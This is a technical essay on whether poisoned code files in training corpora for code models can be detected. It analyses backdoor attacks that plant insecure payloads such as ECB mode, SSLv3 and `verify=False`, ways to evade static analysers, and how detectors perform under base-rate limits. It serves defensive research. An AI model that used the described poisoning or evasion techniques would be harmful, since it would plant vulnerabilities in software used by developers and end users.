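An exact copy of an existing file looks natural but helps the attacker little, because corpus builders remove duplicates. The attacker therefore has to vary the files, and any change could produce code that honest programmers rarely write. For example, if the attacker replaces one safe call with an unsafe one, the rest of the file may still follow good security practice.

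Automatic selection can also treat planted and ordinary examples differently. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026) describes a pool of 1,488 training examples, of which 93 were planted examples of insecure code, some with faulty certificate checks. Two methods each chose the best 15 per cent of the pool. DEITA, which scores how complex and well written an example is, kept all 93 planted examples, while IFD, which scores how much an instruction helps a model to predict the answer, kept none. The planted examples must therefore have differed from the rest of the pool, but they might still have resembled insecure code written without malice, since the comparison was with clean examples in general.

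A corpus doesn't reliably record why someone wrote insecure code, but it sometimes shows the code's setting, such as an application or a test. A corpus that keeps each project's files together, as the Qwen team's did, preserves more of this context. The context helps identify planted files only if attackers choose different settings from honest programmers, for instance if they put malicious code in applications more often than in tests.

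A defender who does not know the payload can search for every weakness in an analyser's rules, which already include `verify=False` and ECB mode, and delete all the matches without working out who wrote them. A poisoned file survives this search only if its payload matches none of the rules. Aghakhani and colleagues avoided a match by replacing part of the payload with random text, which they repeated in an import line near the top of the file. The model learned to copy the missing word from the import line. But these files look less natural, because honest programmers do not put random words in import lines.

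It may be reasonable for a defender to ignore provenance if checking millions of accounts takes too much work, but that choice has no bearing on whether poisoned and ordinary files can be told apart in principle.

### A corpus as a mixture

Let P be the distribution of ordinary files and Q the distribution of poisoned ones. If a share ε of the corpus is poisoned, a file picked at random comes from the mixture

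(1 − ε)P + εQ.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, use this model to work out when detection is possible. Their measure of how much P and Q differ is the total variation distance. For any set of files A, let P(A) be the probability that an ordinary file belongs to A, and Q(A) the probability that a poisoned one does. The distance is the largest gap between the two over all possible sets:

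TV(P, Q) = max |Q(A) − P(A)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no file could come from both. Now let A be the set of files that a detector flags. Its recall is Q(A) and its false positive rate is P(A), so

recall − false positive rate = Q(A) − P(A)
≤ TV(P, Q).

This limit applies to any detector that examines one file at a time, however capable. That includes detectors that make some decisions at random, because their results are an average over the results of deterministic detectors.

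The implications of the limit depend on which files P covers. In the earlier invented example, a search for `verify=False` found 90 per cent of poisoned files and flagged 2 per cent of ordinary ones. The distance between the two groups is therefore at least 0.88, so poisoned files are easy to tell from ordinary files as a whole. They are plausibly indistinguishable only from ordinary files that contain the same payload. From here on, P covers only those ordinary files.

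Suppose the detector sees only where the payload is, and the shares are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Location of the payload | Natural copies | Planted copies |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 50% | 40% |
| Short script | 30% | 30% |
| Application | 20% | 30% |

The distance is 0.1. A detector that flags every application has a recall of 30 per cent and a false positive rate of 20 per cent, and no detector can achieve a larger gap between the two rates here than these 10 percentage points. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the best achievable recall is 1.5 per cent, which comes from flagging one application in 20 at random. The formula's upper limit at that rate is 11 per cent.

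Precision can still be high when the distance is small. If one planted file in ten contained a phrase that no honest programmer had ever written, the distance could be 0.1, but a search for the phrase would flag only poisoned files.

Provenance can make P and Q easier to separate. If the detector is also given the account and the date, P and Q become distributions over files together with those records. The distance between them can then rise but cannot fall, because a detector can ignore the extra information. An exact copy is at distance 0 from the original when only the text is compared, but with account records included, the distance could be close to 1 if attackers always used new accounts and honest programmers rarely did.

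### What share of the matching files is poisoned?

If P and Q are identical, the likelihood ratio is 1 for every file, so reading the file doesn't change the odds that it is poisoned. With m planted copies of a payload and n natural ones, those odds are m to n, and the chance that a flagged file is poisoned is

m / (m + n).

Aghakhani and colleagues planted 160 files in each attack. The payloads also occurred naturally in the public code they had collected, 504, 87 and 7 times. The table shows the result for each payload, then for a corpus with 100 times as many natural copies.

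| Payload | Natural copies, n | Poisoned share with m = 160 | 100 times the natural copies, same m | 100 times both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `send_file()` | 504 | 24% | 0.3% | 24% |
| `yaml.load()` with `yaml.Loader` | 87 | 65% | 1.8% | 65% |
| `jinja2.Template().render()` | 7 | 96% | 19% | 96% |

An investigator who finds a copy of the rarest payload in the smaller corpus can be almost sure that an attacker planted it. For the most common payload in the larger corpus, the investigator would have to read about 316 files for each poisoned one. The last column shows that a larger corpus does not by itself hide poisoned files, because the poisoned share of copies falls only if natural copies increase and planted ones do not.

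These percentages only illustrate the formula; they were not measured on a real corpus. The natural counts come from all 18,310 repositories, but each attack put its 160 files into a training set of 80,000 files. If natural copies were spread evenly, that training set would contain about 65, 11 and 1 natural copies, and the poisoned shares would be 71, 93 and 99 per cent.

The formula is also accurate only if planted and natural copies are equally likely to survive filtering. If a filter removed half of the natural `send_file()` calls and none of the planted ones, the share would rise from 24 to 39 per cent. Removing duplicates could lower the share. In the simplest attack, the 160 files were 16 identical copies of each of ten files. Aghakhani and colleagues used duplicates to allow a fair comparison with another method. If only the ten originals remained, the shares would be 1.9, 10 and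 59 per cent. A real attacker would probably write more varied files.

Finally, n has to include every natural file that resembles the planted ones, and no others. If the planted files all contain the full text of a call, n should not include files that write the call differently.

### Does a larger corpus need more poison?

The best evidence for keeping m fixed comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The attack succeeded if a trained model wrote gibberish after the phrase but normal text without it.

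At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the same hundredfold increase as in the table.

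None of these backdoors involved insecure code. The experiments stopped at about 260 billion training tokens, while the JetBrains model described earlier trained on roughly 40 times as many. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic training after the first stage. In one experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

The kind of trigger probably matters more than any of this. An invented phrase appears only in poisoned documents, so no clean document trains the model to continue it differently. Calls to Requests appear in many ordinary files, most of which presumably leave certificate verification on. An attacker who wants the model to write `verify=False` in every such call has to outweigh those files, and a larger corpus contains more of them.

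Experiments without a special trigger suggest that the share of poisoned data can matter. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models trained on planted public comments that favoured one option over another. In the smallest model, the preference for the favoured option rose by 3.0 percentage points when the comments made up 0.001 per cent of the training tokens, by 9.5 points at 0.01 per cent and by 18.6 points at 0.1 per cent. Later training on instructions removed more of the effect in larger models. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's general loss of accuracy on clean text also follows the poisoned share, roughly as a power law. Although this harm differs from a hidden insecure suggestion, the result is another reason not to treat 250 documents as a universal figure.

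For a payload meant to appear in a common coding task, the column with m fixed may therefore describe attacks that would no longer work. An attacker could choose a narrower trigger, such as calls to one company's server. The planted files would then have fewer secure examples to outweigh, which makes a small fixed m more plausible. But fewer ordinary files would contain insecure calls to that server, so a defender who knew the trigger would find the planted files more easily.

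### Individual files and whole collections

If poisoned files have the same distribution as ordinary insecure files, nobody can identify a poisoned file by examining it on its own. A poisoned corpus may still look different from a clean one, because planting files raises the number of insecure files and the planted ones may resemble each other.

Suppose clean corpora of a certain size contain 504 copies of a payload on average, and the copies occur independently. The number would typically vary by about √504, or 22, so a corpus with 160 planted copies added, 664 in total, would stand out clearly. If the average were 50,400, the typical variation would be about 224, which is more than the 160 planted copies. Real code doesn't fit these assumptions well, since projects copy files from each other and most payloads have no reliable base rate.

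Similarities between poisoned files can also reveal them. Any one of the 160 files in the attack by Aghakhani and colleagues might have come from an honest programmer, but 16 copies of the same file would look suspicious together. An attacker who avoids obvious copies may still leave subtler patterns that are visible only across many files.

Pichler and colleagues calculate how well a detector could do without such resemblance, when an attacker draws each planted file independently from Q. The detector has to decide whether a collection of a given size is clean or contains about m poisoned files, and both are equally likely. Its probability of error is at least

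½ − (m / 2) · TV(P, Q).

With m = 160 and a distance of 0.001, the detector must be wrong at least 42 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. At a distance of 0.00625, this minimum error rate falls to zero, so the formula no longer rules out perfect detection of a poisoned collection. At the same distance, a detector that looks at single files could achieve a recall at most 0.6 percentage points above its false positive rate. The formula does not show that anyone could detect the collection in practice, and a large number of natural copies would make detection harder.

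Researchers have had a similar argument about text written by AI. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) uses the total variation distance between human and AI text to bound how well any detector can classify a single text, and predicts that detection will become harder as models imitate people better. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that if the two distributions differ at all, a detector can tell them apart given enough samples from the same source.

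Weak evidence from independent files adds up when they come from one account, as it did for the assistant that wrote insecure code every time. If an attacker and an ordinary developer were equally likely to write each file (a likelihood ratio of exactly 1), even a million files would add no evidence. Poisoning is harder to detect in a mixed corpus than in either case, because the defender does not know which files belong together unless they use provenance to group them.

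### Triggers as features

In an influential paper on image recognition, *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) object to treating poisoned examples as outliers. They argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data, and that no method can distinguish it from natural features without assumptions about what natural data look like.

In one demonstration, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and left the labels as "cat". A classifier trained on these images tended to label pictures of other things as cats when someone added a hat to them. Cats in hats are unusual but possible, and every label in the poisoned data was correct. A detector that flagged the poisoned images would also have to flag genuine photographs of cats in hats.

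In another example, an attacker can exploit a backdoor that nobody planted. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to an unrelated picture can make a classifier trained on unpoisoned data label the whole picture as a tennis ball.

Khaddaj and colleagues then examine what existing defences have to assume.

| Assumption about the data or the attack | How the defence uses it | When it fails |
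|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples form a separate group inside the model | It removes outliers from the model's internal representations | The attacker designs examples that overlap with clean ones |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | It searches for triggers of that form | The trigger is a hat or another natural object |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model with clean ones | It looks for examples that fail to improve accuracy on the rest | The poisoned examples have correct labels and are useful |
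| Enough clean examples support every feature the model needs | It trains several models on separate parts of the data and combines their answers | Some important features are rare |

Each of these assumptions can fail for code as well. A payload in an ordinary coding task has no special patch, and a model can learn useful things from a poisoned file that is otherwise well written. Many libraries are also so rare that a model needs nearly every available example of their use.

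Because some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be how confidently a model gives an example with the feature its training label, when k training examples have that feature. The strength is the gain from adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

To estimate this, they trained 100,000 small image classifiers for each attack, each on a random part of the data, and measured how including each image affected the results. They proved that a full search would find exactly the poisoned images if the trigger is the strongest feature and their estimates are accurate enough, but that search is too slow, so they used an approximation. In an attack that poisoned 1.5 per cent of the images, the original classifier was right on 20 per cent of images with the trigger. After they removed the images with the highest scores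 and retrained, accuracy on images with the trigger rose to 85 per cent.

The assumption failed in one of the eight experiments. So many images contained the trigger that adding one more made almost no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training each classifier on a smaller part of the data solved the problem.

Something similar could easily happen with code. If hundreds of ordinary files already teach a model to write `send_file()`, one more will have little effect. Khaddaj and colleagues also expect a model to respond weakly to the trigger before any poisoning. But in 12.5 per cent of test cases, at least one of the first ten suggestions from Aghakhani and colleagues' code model already had the weakness associated with `send_file()` before they poisoned the model. Even if the method found the right feature, it would flag every file that has it, poisoned or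 not, and the poisoned share of the flagged files would again be m / (m + n). Training 100,000 versions of a large code model would also be far too expensive.

Poisoned code can be harder to detect than a poisoned image because an attacker can reproduce a piece of code exactly, whereas a hat pasted into a photo may leave traces around its edges. But a plainly written payload is visibly insecure, so a defender can at least list the files that might be poisoned, while a photo of a cat in a hat labeled "cat" contains nothing wrong. In code, the closest counterpart to the hat is the trigger. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary code-formatting style as a trigger in *Poison with Style*, although they fine-tuned the model themselves instead of planting files in a public corpus.

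### Natural backdoors in code models

Code models have natural backdoors too. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, searched for names that could change the results of models trained on clean data. The models' tasks included finding defects, ranking code in search results and summarising functions.

In one example, the results of a search for "Read credentials from file" include insecure code with a secret key written directly into it. When the researchers changed the variable name `path` to `filename` in this code, it rose from sixth place to second. `filename` is hardly suspicious, since it occurs in 3.66 per cent of the model's training examples. In another case, changing `id` to `jupyter_eid` made the model StarCoder describe a function as opening a project, when it actually closes an item.

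Chen, Sun and colleagues trace these effects partly to biases in the data. In code search, `filename` was unusually common in functions whose descriptions contained the target word, "file". Removing `filename` from a longer trigger made the trigger much less effective. But the most biased words worked only slightly better on their own than random words, so biased data cannot be the whole explanation. Some triggers that the researchers' search produced, such as `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, are also names that programmers would be unlikely to write.

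For comparison, the researchers planted artificial triggers such as `testo_init`. These worked nearly every time in defect detection, while natural triggers changed an average of 38 per cent of the results in CodeBERT, an older model. Inside the model, samples with planted triggers formed a separate group, but samples with natural triggers stayed mixed with clean ones. The researchers could therefore tell planted backdoors from natural ones in this experiment, but this may not hold if an attacker uses an ordinary coding task as the trigger, because the artificial names were unusual.

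None of these tasks involved suggesting insecure code. A closer example is in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, which reports that DeepSeek-R1 normally wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases, and that the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2 per cent when the instructions placed the project in Tibet. The location is irrelevant to how the code should be written, so it acted rather like a trigger. But the change in the rate does not show whether someone planted the behaviour or the model acquired it from ordinary training. A defender who finds a backdoor in a code model cannot conclude from that alone that its training data contained poisoned files.

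### Proofs and failed detectors

There appears to be no published proof that poisoned code files are indistinguishable from natural ones. Khaddaj and colleagues support their general claim with examples, and the formal results on undetectable attacks concern different problems.

Pichler and colleagues prove that a detector with no information about the attack cannot work against every possible attack, unless there are very few possible examples. Their formula gives the minimum amount of training data such a detector would need. For files of 1,000 bytes and an error rate of 10 per cent, the minimum is more than 10¹²⁰⁰ files, even if the detector knows the distribution of clean files exactly and poisoned files almost never coincide with clean ones. The calculation treats every string of 1,000 bytes as a possible file, although most are not code.

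The theorem is about the worst case for each detector, which can differ from one detector to another. Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with a simple statistical test that measures data along a single direction. An attacker who knows the direction can alter half of 150 samples without changing how they are distributed along it, so the test does not detect the change. A test along another direction might. The theorem does not rule out a good detector for a known family of payloads, and Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection can work in specific cases.

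Backdoors can be undetectable when the attacker controls the training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest company could train a classifier with a backdoor that no efficient test can find. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for a restricted class of networks, the backdoored and honest models are close in total variation distance, so even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart.

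In the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, the attacker manipulates only the random numbers in the network's first layer and leaves the training data unchanged. Someone who plants files in public repositories cannot control those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that strategies based on poisoned data "likely fail to be undetectable", because earlier researchers had found traces of such strategies inside trained models.

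For code files, the evidence shows only that particular detectors have failed. *Train in Vain* (2026) describes a way for programmers to poison their own code so that others cannot profitably train on it. CodeQL gave identical alerts for the clean and poisoned versions of 984 Java samples. A classifier trained on 100,000 examples, half of them poisoned, did no better, because any setting that caught more poison also flagged too much clean code. The paper concludes that this classifier had not learned a stable signature of the poison, and it presents the result "not as evidence of theoretical undetectability". A different classifier might still detect the poison.

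## How detectors perform when insecure code is common

In the first poisoning experiment on code completion, Schuster and colleagues also tested whether a defender could find the poisoned files. A clean model sometimes suggested the attack's payloads, so honest programmers had evidently already put the same code in the training data.

### Three payloads in 2,800 repositories

Schuster and colleagues took 3,400 of the most-starred Python repositories in a GitHub archive and trained two models on 2,800 of them. One followed the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and processed code as plain text. The other followed Pythia, a design Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. It used a program's syntax tree and suggested only the name after a dot, such as `MODE_CBC` in `AES.MODE_CBC`.

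ECB was one of three payloads. Another was SSLv3, an obsolete protocol that lets an attacker who intercepts a connection steal passwords. Programmers can easily select it by mistake because `PROTOCOL_SSLv3` differs by one character from `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, which despite its name selects the newer TLS versions. The third was a low iteration count for turning a password into an encryption key. Programs do this by running the password through a hash function many times, so that each guess takes an attacker more work. Experts recommended at least 1,000 rounds, and the payload used far fewer.

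For each payload, Schuster and colleagues added 800 poisoned files to the training data. For ECB and SSLv3 they also added files that used other parts of the same library, so that the models would still complete those parts well. They then took 1,500 files from repositories outside the training data, inserted a line where the programmer has to choose a setting, and recorded the suggestions. The GPT-2 model gave these results:

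| Payload | Probability, clean model | Probability, poisoned model | Top suggestion, clean model | Top suggestion, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | 7.8% | 88.2% | 0% of tests | 100% of tests |
| SSLv3 | 21.4% | 60.9% | 2.2% | 90.5% |
| Low iteration count | 8.0% | 24.5% | 0.6% | 77.4% |

The clean model had learned from ordinary code to give SSLv3 a probability of about one in five. ECB was among its first five suggestions in every test, so seeing ECB there would have given a developer no reason to suspect an attack. Poisoning did not make the model noticeably worse at other completions, and the right answer was still among its first five suggestions about 93 per cent of the time.

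The attack worked less well on Pythia. The probability of SSLv3 rose from 0.0 to 36.9 per cent, but ECB stayed at 0.0.

Schuster and colleagues also tried to limit the payload to a single project. They put text typical of that project, such as the name of one of its modules, into the insecure files and left it out of matching secure ones. In the GPT-2 model, the probability of ECB rose from 7.4 to 48.7 per cent in the chosen projects, but it also rose from 8.0 to 32.0 per cent elsewhere.

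Checking for unusually large repositories would not have helped much. Only 1.5 per cent of repositories were as big as one holding all 800 of the attacker's files would be. But repositories with more than 180,000 lines supplied about 42 per cent of the training code, so a builder could hardly drop them all. The attacker could also spread the files over several repositories.

### Two detectors that look inside the model

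Schuster and colleagues then tried two detectors that other researchers had developed for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into labelled classes. Both detectors use activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) starts from the idea that a model can give a poisoned example and an ordinary one the same label for different reasons. It recognises the ordinary example by the features of its class and the poisoned one by the trigger, so their activations should differ. For code, the method works like this:

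1. Run each file through the trained model and record the activations of the last layer.
2. Compress each file's activations to ten numbers that keep the main differences between files.
3. Split the files into two groups. The k-means algorithm does this by assigning each file to the nearer of two centres, moving each centre to the average of its files, and repeating.
4. Treat one of the groups as poisoned.

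The other method comes from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). Let R(x) be the activations for file x, and μ their average over all files. The defender finds the direction v along which the files vary most and gives each file the score

s(x) = ((R(x) − μ) · v)².

The defender removes the highest-scoring files and retrains the model. This works if the poisoned files cause the data's large spread along v.

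*Spectral Signatures* also states when the method is reliable. If a share ε of the files is poisoned, there must be a cut-off with a share below ε of the ordinary files beyond it and a share below ε of the poisoned files within it. Flagging everything beyond the cut-off then gives a false positive rate below ε and a recall above 1 − ε. Out of N files, the defender flags more than ε(1 − ε)N poisoned files and fewer than that many ordinary ones, so precision is above 50 per cent. The condition gets stricter as poison gets rarer. With one poisoned file in 1,000, the method must wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary files.

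Both methods normally compare examples that share a label, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes the same procedure for code models. A completion model has no small set of labels, so Schuster and colleagues compared clean and poisoned inputs together. They also gave the defender some of the attacker's poisoned files to set up the detectors, which a real defender would not have.

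| Model and payload | Clustering: false positive rate | Clustering: recall | Spectral: false positive rate | Spectral: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 81.0% | 86.0% | 83.2% | 80.0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 45.0% | 75.0% | 48.8% | 43.0% |
| GPT-2, ECB, one project | 41.2% | 92.3% | 89.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3, one project | 42.9% | 73.0% | 57.2% | 57.0% |
| Pythia, ECB | 87.5% | 100.0% | 54.8% | 39.0% |
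| Pythia, SSLv3 | 33.6% | 100.0% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Pythia, ECB, one project | 54.9% | 100.0% | 50.1% | 42.3% |
| Pythia, SSLv3, one project | 44.5% | 99.7% | 17.8% | 100.0% |

The false positive rates range from 17.8 to 89.8 per cent. High recall alone does not show that a detector works, because flagging 81 per cent of all files at random will also catch about 81 per cent of the poisoned ones. The useful measure is the gap between recall and the false positive rate, which the total variation distance limits for any detector. For ECB in the GPT-2 model, clustering achieved a gap of 5 percentage points. In six of its eight tests, the spectral method's recall was lower than its false positive rate, so flagging the same number of files at random would have caught more poisoned ones.

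The spectral method did well only against SSLv3 in Pythia. Before the attack, SSLv3 was among Pythia's first five suggestions in about 4 per cent of tests, compared with 91 per cent for GPT-2. Poison may be easier to detect when it teaches a model something new. But both models had learned from the same repositories, so the number of natural copies of SSLv3 cannot explain why the detector did better on Pythia than on GPT-2.

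A defender can also try to repair the model without finding the poisoned files. Schuster and colleagues removed the least active 80 per cent of last-layer units and then trained the model further on trusted code. This reduced the GPT-2 model's probability for ECB from 88.2 to 0.2 per cent, but its accuracy on ordinary completions fell by about two percentage points. The method also requires code that the defender knows to be clean.

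### Secure and insecure twins

Later experiments used models that write code from an English description. Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, poisoned the training data of such models by leaving the description unchanged and replacing secure code with an insecure version that does the same job. In one example, the code configures an encrypted connection. The secure version checks the server's name and requires a valid certificate. The attacker turns off both checks by changing `True` to `False` and `CERT_REQUIRED` to `CERT_NONE`. Poisoning less than 3 per cent of the training data was enough to make the models write vulnerable code, and the pre-trained models still wrote correct programs as often as before.

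In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) tested three detectors against this attack, replacing 0 to 20 per cent of the 1,200 training samples with insecure versions. The three models, CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, are small by current standards. The table shows results for the spectral method on CodeT5+, where it worked best, and for the static analyser Semgrep, which analyses the samples without using a model.

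| Poisoned share | Spectral: precision | Spectral: recall | Semgrep: precision | Semgrep: recall | Clean samples that Semgrep flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | – | – | 91 of 1,200 |
| 5% | 14% | 28% | 30% | 58% | 80 of 1,140 |
| 10% | 21% | 21% | 54% | 61% | 62 of 1,080 |
| 20% | 50% | 25% | 80% | 62% | 38 of 960 |

The spectral method's best F1 score was 0.34. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged roughly 120 samples at every poisoning rate, and it flagged about a tenth of the samples even when none was poisoned. With CodeBERT at 20 per cent poisoning, only 3 per cent of the samples it flagged were poisoned, a far smaller share than in a random selection. Activation clustering's best F1 score was 0.40. On clean data, it flagged from 1 to 61 per cent of the samples, depending on the model and the version of the method.

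Semgrep did best, with an F1 score of 0.70 at 20 per cent poisoning. Its recall barely changed as the poisoned share rose. Its precision improved, partly because there was more poison to find and partly because false alarms fell from 91 to 38. False alarms probably fell because each poisoned sample replaced its secure twin, which removed any false alarm about that twin. If so, Semgrep had flagged 53 of the 240 secure twins (22 per cent), compared with 38 of the other 960 clean samples (4 per cent). Secure code for a sensitive task often calls the same functions as the insecure version, which could be why Semgrep flagged the twins more often.

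Improta had checked by hand that the clean samples were safe, so the training set contained little or no insecure code from honest programmers. Semgrep therefore only had to distinguish insecure code from secure code. In a public corpus, a defender also has to distinguish planted insecure code from insecure code that honest programmers wrote, and Semgrep's rules don't help with that. For the same kinds of programming task, poisoned samples should be harder to detect in a real corpus than in this test.

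### One poisoned file in 1,000

Even Improta's lowest poisoning rate was one sample in 20. Suppose instead that 100 files in a corpus of 100,000 are poisoned, and that an analyser has a recall of 60 per cent and a false positive rate of 7.6 per cent, the rate at which Semgrep flagged the wholly clean set. It will flag 60 poisoned files and 0.076 × 99,900, or about 7,592, ordinary ones. Its precision is

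60 / (60 + 7,592) = 0.8 per cent.

An investigator would have to read about 128 flagged files for each poisoned one.

The false positive rate could well be lower than 7.6 per cent in ordinary code, even though more of that code is insecure. Improta's samples came largely from security test collections, while most functions in a public corpus have little to do with security. Improta and colleagues found that Semgrep raised a security warning on about 1 per cent of functions in The Stack. The next table shows precision at false positive rates of 7.6 and 1 per cent, with recall fixed at 60 per cent.

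| Poisoned share | Precision at a 7.6% false positive rate | Precision at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 66% | 94% |
| 1 in 20 | 29% | 76% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.4% | 38% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 5.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 0.6% |

Intrusion detection researchers have known this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a program that searches a network's activity logs for break-ins. He assumed a small site with a million log records and two break-ins a day, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 was suspicious. If the program caught all of these and wrongly flagged one ordinary record in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. For two-thirds to be real, it could wrongly flag no more than about one ordinary record in 100,000.

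Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited far more by its false alarm rate than by its ability to recognise break-ins. The same is true of detecting poisoned files. If one file in 1,000 is poisoned, raising the analyser's recall from 60 to 100 per cent would increase precision only from 0.8 to 1.3 per cent. Halving the false positive rate instead would increase precision slightly more. For half of the flagged files to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall from 7.6 to 0.06 per cent.

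Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records while break-ins would probably not increase as quickly. Training corpora may likewise be growing faster than the number of poisoned files in them. Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the size of the training set, although their backdoors did not involve insecure code. If 250 files were enough to poison a corpus as large as the smallest training version of The Stack v2, they would make up about one file in 350,000. At Semgrep's rates in Improta's test, an analyser would flag about 44,000 ordinary files for each poisoned one.

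### Poison that is not insecure

Some poisoned code contains no vulnerabilities for a security analyser to find. FunPoison, which *Train in Vain* proposes for deterring unauthorised training, inserts short fragments that compile and run but do not affect what the program does. A model trained on them learns to write pointless code and gets worse at programming.

CodeQL's identical alerts for clean and poisoned code are weak evidence of how it would handle insecure payloads. The fragments contained no vulnerability, and none of the 33 CodeQL rules in the test was about security. The rules checked for problems such as unused parameters and faulty locks. Only one rule produced any alerts, on 4.3 per cent of the samples in both the clean and poisoned versions. The test also used only 164 programs, each repeated six times to make 984 samples.

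Four other detectors in the same study did raise different numbers of alerts on clean and poisoned code. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, they performed as follows:

| Detector | False positive rate | Recall | Poisoned share after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 7% | 6% | 1.0% |
| Activation clustering | 14% | 13% | 1.0% |
| KillBadCode | 24% | 38% | 0.8% |
| DeCoMa | 42% | 49% | 0.9% |

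KillBadCode looks for words that make code less predictable, and DeCoMa looks for unusual combinations of code patterns. Both were designed for code and did better than chance. But deleting everything DeCoMa flagged would remove 42 per cent of the clean code and lower the poisoned share of the data only from 1.0 to 0.9 per cent.

### Deleting every flagged file

Low precision matters less to a builder who deletes flagged files without reading them, but at Semgrep's rates, deletion would leave 40 of the 100 poisoned files in the corpus. If an attack needed a fixed number of surviving files, the attacker could make up for the deletion by planting 250 files instead of 100.

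That calculation uses the same recall for every payload, but 60 per cent is an average over many kinds of weakness. Recall should be close to 100 per cent for a plainly written `verify=False`, so deletion could stop that attack. For a payload that no rule covers, recall should be close to zero. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that some attacks also hide the payload from analysers.

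#### What the builder loses

Deleting every function with a security warning would remove only about 1 per cent of functions. Deleting every file that contains such a function would remove more code. If each file has 20 functions and the warnings are independent, about 18 per cent of files will contain at least one warning, though the true figure is probably lower because warnings cluster in certain files. A builder could delete only the flagged functions, but the remaining code in the file might then call functions that no longer exist.

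Deleting flagged code would also mainly remove code that deals with security. Improta's results suggest that Semgrep flags secure code for sensitive tasks several times as often as other secure code. Deletion would also remove analyser tests that need insecure examples, programs that must decrypt old ECB archives, and handwritten counter modes built on ECB. For some tasks, few examples would remain. In the collection that Aghakhani and colleagues searched, a rule against `send_file()` would delete most examples of sending a file with Flask, including harmless ones with a fixed path.

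#### What a model loses

In Improta and colleagues' experiment, the models trained on the full and the cleaned sets scored almost the same on a programming test, but the test had only 164 problems. In a larger comparison, the models wrote functions from more than half a million descriptions, and both produced an exact copy of the human version about 11 per cent of the time.

These results are good evidence that deletion does little harm to a model's general ability. They do not show whether the model got worse at cryptography or at maintaining old systems, because the researchers did not report results for those tasks separately. They also do not show the effect of deleting insecure test code, because neither training set included test functions.

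The benefit is harder to judge. Semgrep flagged fewer than half as many functions from the model trained on cleaned code, but Semgrep had also chosen which functions to delete. The model therefore learned to avoid code that Semgrep flags, and it could still write insecure code that Semgrep does not recognise. Two of the researchers read 400 of the warnings and agreed that the code broke Semgrep's rules in 97.75 per cent of them, but they did not assess whether the code was dangerous where it ran.

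For example, both models wrote a function to hash a vehicle's listing number. The model trained on everything used MD5, and the model trained on the cleaned set used SHA-256. MD5 would probably do no harm here, since nothing in the function's description suggests that the number is secret or that anyone would want to forge it. Still, using SHA-256 has no drawback, and the same habit would help in a program where the choice of hash mattered.

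Improta and colleagues trained a model on filtered code, as did Xia and Alalfi. Neither team planted poison in the training data, so neither measured how well deletion stops an attack.

Deletion has one advantage over detection, which is that removing ordinary files that use ECB should make even a clean model less likely to suggest it. Users are safer whether the bad suggestion came from an attacker or a careless programmer. A builder who would rather keep those files can scan the finished model for the effects of poisoning, as Yan and colleagues do.

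## What a successful attack must still change

An attacker who publishes exact copies of honest files still wants to raise P(payload | trigger), the probability that a model trained on them writes the payload when the trigger is present. A corpus that has this effect must differ overall from a clean corpus, even if each planted file looks ordinary. This is the main objection to the claim that poisoned data are indistinguishable from ordinary data.

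### Why the whole corpus has to differ

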